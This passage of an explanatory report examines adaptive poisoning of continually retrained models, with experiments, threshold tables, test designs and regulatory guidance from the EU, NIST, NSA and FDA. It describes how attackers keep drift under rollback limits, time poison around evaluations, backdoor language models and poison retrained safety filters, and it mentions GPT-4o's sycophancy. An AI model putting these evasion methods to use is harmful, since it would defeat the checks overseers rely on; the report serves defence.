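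Karunanidhi also tried ranking the agent's memories by how trustworthy their sources were. The default setting had no measurable effect. A stronger one raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70% in a test where most untrusted material was harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the agent could no longer retrieve them, and accuracy fell to 4%. An attacker who noticed such a rule could try to get a trusted source to repeat the attacker's claim. Karunanidhi cites Louck's work on attackers who do this through the agent's own summaries.

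Any harm such checks do in everyday use can be small and hard to detect. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four memory defences on ordinary conversations with no attacker. One defence, which checked each memory when it was retrieved, withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. A reviewer examined a sample of 50 withheld memories and found a good reason to withhold only two. Accuracy didn't measurably fall, but the test covered only five conversations and could have missed a loss of two or three percentage points.

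### Limiting each update

Clipping shrinks any update that is longer than a set limit, so no single batch can move the model very far. The table shows how it affected the two attacks on an image classifier described earlier, one with a single poisoned batch and one with a long quiet phase. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* gives the classifier's accuracy after the final batch, which was about 83% without an attack:

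| Clipping limit | One poisoned batch | Clean batch after 1,000 steps of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 83.4% | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 81.0% |

A clipping limit of 1 stopped the first attack completely but only weakened the second. An attacker who pushes in the same direction for 1,000 steps at a limit of 0.1 can move the model as far as one who pushes for 10 steps at a limit of 10. Clipping mainly slows an attacker down, which helps if somebody uses the extra time to look for the attack. It also slows learning from honest data, noticeably so at the tightest limits.

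The researchers ran the poisoned images from a related attack through four anomaly detectors. Images designed for the quiet phase looked more typical to the detectors than those from a one-step attack. The results are average scores, so they don't show how many poisoned images a detector would catch at a given rate of false alarms.

Averaging the last few checkpoints before release also weakens sudden changes. Suppose the provider releases the average of the last ten checkpoints, and one round of poison raises the rate of a false answer from 5% to 10% in the newest checkpoint. If the averaged model changes in proportion, the rate rises to only 5.5% in the first release. The attacker would need about 31,000 answers from each version to detect that change reliably, instead of about 430. But if the poison keeps working, its full effect appears after ten releases. Averaging also delays legitimate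 improvements by an average of four and a half releases.

Collinge and colleagues combined a fast learner with one that learned a thousand times more slowly. The system tested both on 200 clean examples and gave more weight to whichever was doing better. Before the attack, the fast learner had 92% of the weight. When the attacker began supplying about 17% of the data, the fast learner's weight fell to 8%, and the slow learner limited the damage. The fast learner regained its weight once it recovered. But the switch depends on the 200 examples, so a backdoor that affected none of them wouldn't trigger it.

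### Testing the result and rolling back

A developer can test each checkpoint on held-out data, compare it with the previous one and restore the old version if the results are worse. But if staff do this only when accuracy drops by two percentage points between checkpoints, an attacker who lowers it by half a point per release will avoid a restore every time and reduce accuracy by five points over ten releases. Staff can catch this by also comparing each checkpoint with a much older one, but they must then allow for more legitimate change, because a model that has learned from a month of new mail should differ from last month's.

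A rollback discards good training along with the bad, and it may return the model to a state that a watching attacker has already tested. An attacker who only wants to stop the model from improving could deliberately set off the alarm that triggers a rollback. A developer can recover some of the good training by retraining on the unpoisoned data, but must first work out which data that is.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of rollback against an attacker who reacts to it. The experiment by Collinge and colleagues comes closest, since switching to the slow learner is similar to restoring an older model, but their attacker didn't respond to the switch.

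### What a fair test would compare

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) offers a useful way to test defences, though it concerns misleading web pages rather than training data. Its fixed attacker uses the same page against every defence, while its adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and can revise the page over up to ten rounds of feedback. The researchers refine the attack separately for each defence, so a defence can't score well just because the attack was built for a different one.

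A poisoning test should also let the attacker see every checkpoint and choose when to use the poison. The comparison attacker, who can't watch training, needs the same knowledge of the defence, the same amount of poison and the same computing time to plan. Otherwise the test can't separate the benefit of watching from the benefit of knowing the defence, and Koh and colleagues' results suggest that knowing the defence helps a lot.

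The most informative result is the gap between the two attackers' success rates, with and without the defence. Suppose that without a defence the static attacker succeeds 60% of the time and the adaptive attacker, who watches training, succeeds 70% of the time. A filter lowers these rates to 10% and 50%. A test with only the static attacker would show a 50-point improvement, but the improvement against the adaptive attacker is 20 points. The filter also widens the gap from 10 points to 40, so watching training helps the attacker much more than it did before.

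Tests of a defence should report how many honest examples it rejects at the threshold the developer would use. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) found that 12 of 21 published evaluations of defences for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents omit this figure. The researchers also found that several defences relied on an accidental clue in how the test poison was made. When they removed the clue, the defences still ranked poisoned documents as more suspicious than clean ones but could no longer separate the two at the chosen threshold.

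### A test for a model trained on feedback

Researchers could run such a test on a small open language model as follows:

1. Train the model for ten rounds, with 2,000 ratings per round. Use a separate model to imitate honest users, and have it rate the current checkpoint's answers so that honest feedback changes as the model does.
2. Give each attacker 200 votes, or 1% of the total, to spend whenever they like.
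3. Have the static attacker choose all the prompts, the timing and a rule for voting before the first round. The adaptive attacker can question every checkpoint and change the plan. Both know the defence and can rehearse on their own copy of the starting model.
4. Run each attack with and without the defence. Also train without an attacker in both cases, to measure what the defence costs.
5. After every round, ask plain questions that neither attacker used, and record the false answers and any alarms.

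If the attack's success rate typically varies by ten percentage points between runs, the researchers need about 16 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap. With six kinds of run and ten rounds per run, that makes 960 rounds of training. This would take less than 1,000 hours on one graphics processor at the speed Hillel and colleagues reported, plus the time needed to question the checkpoints.

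### Showing the attacker less

A developer can also reduce what an attacker gains by watching, for example by releasing new versions less often. In the running-average example from earlier sections, an attacker who saw the current estimate and pushed it further from zero raised the squared error to about 0.11, while the best static attack, sending +3 every time, raised it to 0.095. If the attacker follows the same rule but sees the estimate ten steps late, the error is only about 0.09, slightly less than with the static attack. A cleverer rule might recover a little of the advantage.

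The delay works because an old value loses all but about a third of its influence on this learner within ten steps, so the attacker is reacting to an estimate that has since changed. But a backdoor in a language model can last for months. A delay would slow that attack, but an attacker who learns a month late that the backdoor failed can still use the information.

Training on a random part of the data can, in theory, cancel out the advantage an attacker gains from having seen the dataset. It also makes a failed attempt harder for the attacker to interpret. If the provider uses a random half of the day's reports, the spammer can't tell whether the filter caught a report or the provider didn't draw it. But a spammer who sends ten copies of a report can be almost certain that the provider will draw at least one. The provider also loses half of the honest reports, which could matter if only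 a few users have noticed a new scam.

Withholding scores is easier. The attackers who imitated normal voters on Chatbot Arena relied on its public ranking. Hiding the ranking would make this harder, but they could probably estimate it from other benchmarks, and one of the attacks was difficult to detect even without imitation. A provider training a chatbot on votes has less reason than Chatbot Arena to publish such information. It can stop telling users whether a vote counted or why it rejected one, and most honest users would lose little.

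Hiding whole checkpoints has a more serious drawback, because some faults, like GPT-4o's sycophancy, become clear only after release. If a provider moves from weekly to monthly releases, an attacker gets about a quarter as many chances to observe the model. But a fault that only users notice could then stay in the product for a month instead of a week, and each release would combine more changes, making the cause harder to find. Keeping vote records secret would also have hindered the two studies of Chatbot Arena, which both used past votes to find the site's weaknesses.

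Providers can partly avoid this drawback by holding back routine updates but restoring an older version immediately when someone finds a serious fault. They could also give trusted outside testers access to every checkpoint before its release. The attacker would still learn something from an emergency repair, but users wouldn't have to wait for the next scheduled release to get a safe model.

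## What adaptive poisoning means for the people overseeing a model

A provider can restore an older model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, only after somebody notices a fault. With a spam filter, that person is often a user who finds fraud in the inbox or a wanted message in the spam folder. The user reports the mistake by pressing a button, but spammers can use the same button to submit false reports.

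### The same channel carries corrections and poison

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, describes training from human feedback as a way to curb a model's harmful behaviour. It also lists this training among the stages that attackers can poison, since developers may collect the feedback from large numbers of people.

Suppose an attacker uses 50 accounts to report a rival's invoices as spam. The provider could block this by ignoring any complaint until 100 accounts have made it. But if 40 honest users a day report a new scam, the filter won't learn from their reports until the third day. A higher threshold would block larger attacks but delay honest corrections longer.

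Instead of training on users' reports, the provider could have staff read them, check the messages by hand and correct the filter. Meta did something similar with its chat characters, whose main reward signal came from trained annotators. This can work well for serious faults that many people notice. But if each report takes a minute to check, ten people working eight hours can check 4,800 a day, which is less than 0.5% of a million reports. The provider can therefore still correct some faults without training on reports, but more slowly, and only the faults that staff choose to look at.

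The loss is greatest on subjects that few people vote on. If only 20 users a month correct the filter's handling of invoices in Welsh, 50 dishonest accounts can easily outvote them. But staff are unlikely to spot mistakes in Welsh invoices, so those 20 users may be the provider's only source of corrections.

### Approving a model that keeps changing

Someone who approves a model has tested only one version of it. If the developer releases a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, that version will be 33 releases out of date by the end of a seven-day test like Meta's.

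A computer can run and score some useful tests well within five hours. For example, if a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 typical requests, a test with 3,000 typical requests has a 95% chance of catching it at least once. But such a test will miss most backdoors, and any fault that nobody has programmed the computer to look for. GPT-4o's sycophancy became clear only after two or three days of public use. A model updated every five hours would have changed about 10 to 14 times by then.

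Usually, five hours of feedback changes a model very little, so last week's evaluation is still good evidence about today's version. The main counterexample is the sudden collapse that Pang and colleagues produced after a long quiet phase, but their attack needed control over updates that ordinary users of a large service don't have.

The reply is weaker when many updates have accumulated. A developer could therefore run automatic tests on every release and a slower evaluation on one release a week. Choosing that release at random would help, because an attacker who knew the schedule could try to time the poison so that its effect faded before each evaluation. Random timing does little against a lasting backdoor that none of the evaluations would trigger.

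### Small changes that add up

Suppose a spam filter misses 2% of a fixed set of 10,000 fraud emails when staff first approve it. The provider releases a new filter every week and rejects it if its miss rate is more than one percentage point above the previous filter's. An attacker raises the miss rate by 0.4 points a week.

The provider can add a second check that always uses the approved filter as its reference and rejects any new filter whose miss rate is more than three points higher. The table shows what each check would find if the attack continued:

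| Week | Fraud emails missed | Rise since last week (limit: 1 point) | Rise since approval (limit: 3 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 3.6% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 4.8% | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 5.2% | 0.4 | 3.2: rejected |
| 20 | 10.0% | 0.4 | 8.0: rejected |

With only the weekly check, the provider would accept every filter, and after 20 weeks the filter would miss five times as much fraud as it did at the start. The comparison with the approved version stops the attack in week 8.

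Tightening the weekly limit would be a poor substitute, because honest retraining also moves the miss rate. Suppose it moves the rate up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points a week. A weekly limit of 0.3 points would stop the attack sooner, but it would also reject about one honest release in 15. Over 16 weeks, the random changes partly cancel out, and their total has a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. The attacker's changes all go the same way and add up to 6.4 points, so the two are much easier to tell apart over a longer period.

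The attacker doesn't need to watch the filter, since a similar small push every week might be enough. Watching becomes more useful once the provider has a fixed reference, because an attacker who can estimate the miss rate from test messages could stop just short of the three-point limit and hold the filter there. The limit still protects users, because the attacker can no longer keep making the filter worse.

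Staff will have to replace the approved version from time to time, because a good filter has to change. If they approve a new version every three months and let the miss rate rise by three points each time, an attacker could add up to 12 points in a year. Staff can prevent this by also setting an absolute limit, such as a 5% miss rate on the original fraud emails. They will also need to add new fraud emails to the test, because a filter could catch all the old ones and still miss every new scam.

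### Filters that learn from attacks

Developers often put a separate safety filter around a chatbot to block dangerous requests. People keep finding new ways past these filters, so some developers retrain them on the attempts they catch, which means attackers supply part of the training data. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can poison this data to make the filters block harmless requests or miss harmful ones.

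Other security software has the same problem. Vassilev and colleagues describe an incident at VirusTotal, a service that collects and classifies suspicious files. The service misclassified a family of ransomware because someone had submitted many similar samples from that family. They also cite research on software that detects attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain this software because a plant's normal signals change over time, and the retraining gives an attacker a chance to make a later attack look normal.

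A developer could avoid this risk by never retraining the filter, but then every new method of getting past it would keep working until staff found another way to block it. Attackers are almost certain to find such methods, whereas poisoning is only a possibility, so retraining is probably still the better choice.

Before releasing a retrained filter, staff need to test whether it misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. A filter that blocks all of last month's attacks may also have started blocking ordinary questions about chemistry. Staff also shouldn't rely on the filter to choose which conversations they review, because they would never see the harmful requests it missed. Reviewing a small random sample of the conversations it allowed would give them some chance of finding those requests.

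### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act deals with feedback loops and data poisoning in separate paragraphs of the same article, given in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The article covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes some hiring systems and some medical devices. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary spam filter or coding assistant.

Paragraph 4 applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that these systems' biased outputs will influence their later inputs. Paragraph 5 requires developers to make high-risk systems resilient to outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. The measures must include, where appropriate, ways to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

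Neither paragraph mentions an attacker who reacts to a model's updates, but both are worded broadly enough that they could apply. Such an attacker uses a feedback loop to deliver poison. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses feedback loops under non-adversarial robustness, which concerns changes that can happen without an attack. If developers and regulators divide the work the same way, one team might test the feedback loop with honest users while another tests for poisoning with a fixed dataset, and nobody would test what happens when an attacker uses the loop.

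Paragraph 5 also refers to "unauthorised third parties", but a chatbot's users usually have permission to vote on its answers. A court might decide that someone who votes dishonestly to change the model has gone beyond that permission, though the article doesn't settle the question.

These requirements don't apply yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. Artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates for Article 15. The law that set these dates took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The same law lets the EU limit how far the Act applies to medical devices and certain other products already covered by laws with similar requirements for AI.

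### What US and allied agencies recommend

NIST's taxonomy is voluntary for developers. In it, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. A reader could describe an adaptive attacker by combining two of the listed abilities, control over some training data and access to the model's answers. But the taxonomy has no separate category for an attacker who uses each update to plan the next round of poisoning.

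They come closest in their account of real attacks on Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal. In all three cases, they write, attackers prepared the poison after the first release and counted on the model to keep updating. An attacker can do that without looking at the updates.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to verify a model again each time new data or user feedback goes into it, and to protect that feedback as carefully as the original training data. A model updated as often as Cursor's would need more than 30 rounds of checks a week, so most would have to be automatic.

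The agencies also recommend a signed record of every change to the data, including data for RLHF. This would make an attack much easier to undo, because staff could trace a suspicious batch of votes and find out which checkpoints the developer had trained on it. However, a signature shows only who supplied a vote and that nobody has altered it since, not whether the vote was honest.

Some of the other advice from the NSA and its partners would be less reliable against an attacker who adapts. They suggest that gradual changes in a model's performance are more likely to come from natural changes in the data, while abrupt ones are more likely to come from an attack. This may be a sensible guide to which problem to investigate first. But an attacker who knows this advice, or who learns from rejected updates that large changes attract attention, has a good reason to go slowly. Overseers could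 also mistake a harmless cause for an attack, since GPT-4o changed abruptly when nobody was attacking it.

They also recommend adding clean training data to outnumber the poison if there are few poisoned examples. This may not work well against backdoors in language models, since extra clean text gave little protection in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

The NSA and its partner agencies do consider one attacker who reacts to events. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, and many developers train on these copies. An attacker can edit pages just before they are copied, leaving volunteers no time to remove the false text. According to research the agencies cite, attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The agencies suggest copying the pages in a random order, or freezing edits long enough to review them before copying. This attacker needs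 to know the timetable but doesn't need to see the model. A provider that trains on user feedback could use a similar defence by varying which hours' votes it includes in each update.

### Approving the changes in advance

US medical-device rules offer a way to approve a model that will keep changing. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future updates along with the device. If an update follows the plan, the manufacturer doesn't have to apply again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

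1. A description of each planned change.
2. The methods for making and testing it, including the results that the new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks.

The FDA's current version, from 2025, keeps this structure. The guidance isn't binding, but the law behind it lets manufacturers skip a new application only for changes consistent with an approved plan.

Suppose a plan lets a manufacturer retrain software that looks for skin cancer, as long as each new version finds at least 90% of the cancers in a test set. This minimum stays fixed from one release to the next, whereas a limit on how much each release can change could let small declines add up. The manufacturer generally can't lower the minimum to 85% without a new application, because that would change the approved plan. In the 2024 text, the FDA says it will consider plans that include automatic updates,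 and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on how far these updates can go.

The FDA uses a fixed reference version in one of its main approval routes, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has an approved plan for changes, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that the FDA approved before any of those changes. This prevents a series of small updates from lowering the standard for the next device. The reference can still change, because manufacturers can use an updated version for comparison once the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

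The 2024 guidance's recommendations on describing and approving changes concern the manufacturer's own improvements and don't mention an attacker who tries to influence those improvements, or who watches each update and responds. Some of the recommendations would still help. The FDA advises manufacturers to keep test data separate from training data and, in general, to collect the two from different sites. A hospital that supplied poisoned scans for training would then not also supply the scans used to test the new version. But if a backdoored version passed the tests, an approved plan would let the manufacturer release it without a new FDA review.

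### How seriously to take the threat

Adaptive poisoning is probably rare. Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning attacks are difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. Large providers filter the feedback they collect and combine it with other signals, and most of their users are honest. As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a case of an attacker steering a large model from one update to the next.

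Honest users' votes strongly protect a model against broad changes. Suppose users cast a million votes on a chatbot's answers between two releases, 70% of them positive, and an attacker adds 1,000 negative ones. The positive share falls only to 69.9%. But if just 200 of the honest votes are about a particular drug, and all 1,000 of the attacker's are, the attacker has cast 83% of the votes about that drug. The provider might well notice a sixfold jump in votes about one drug. It would be less likely to notice 50 false votes, which would still make up a fifth of the votes about the drug.

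A small company's agent has much less protection than a large chatbot. It may act on a single stored note from an email, with no votes from honest users to outweigh it. Evidence from large chatbots is therefore a poor guide to the risk for such agents. A small company is also less likely to have staff who would detect an attack and report it.

The lack of a confirmed case matters more for some precautions than for others. Comparing each release with a fixed reference version and retesting after every update are worth doing even if nobody ever attacks. Users' honest votes helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and agents in Zhao and colleagues' experiments became less safe after completing harmless tasks. Repeated tests can catch changes like these if they include checks for them.

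Delaying releases or ignoring small groups of voters is harder to justify, because these measures hurt honest users every day. A provider that has found no sign of an attack could reasonably leave the public channel open and keep the stricter limits ready for subjects where a few false votes could do serious harm, such as medicines or payments.
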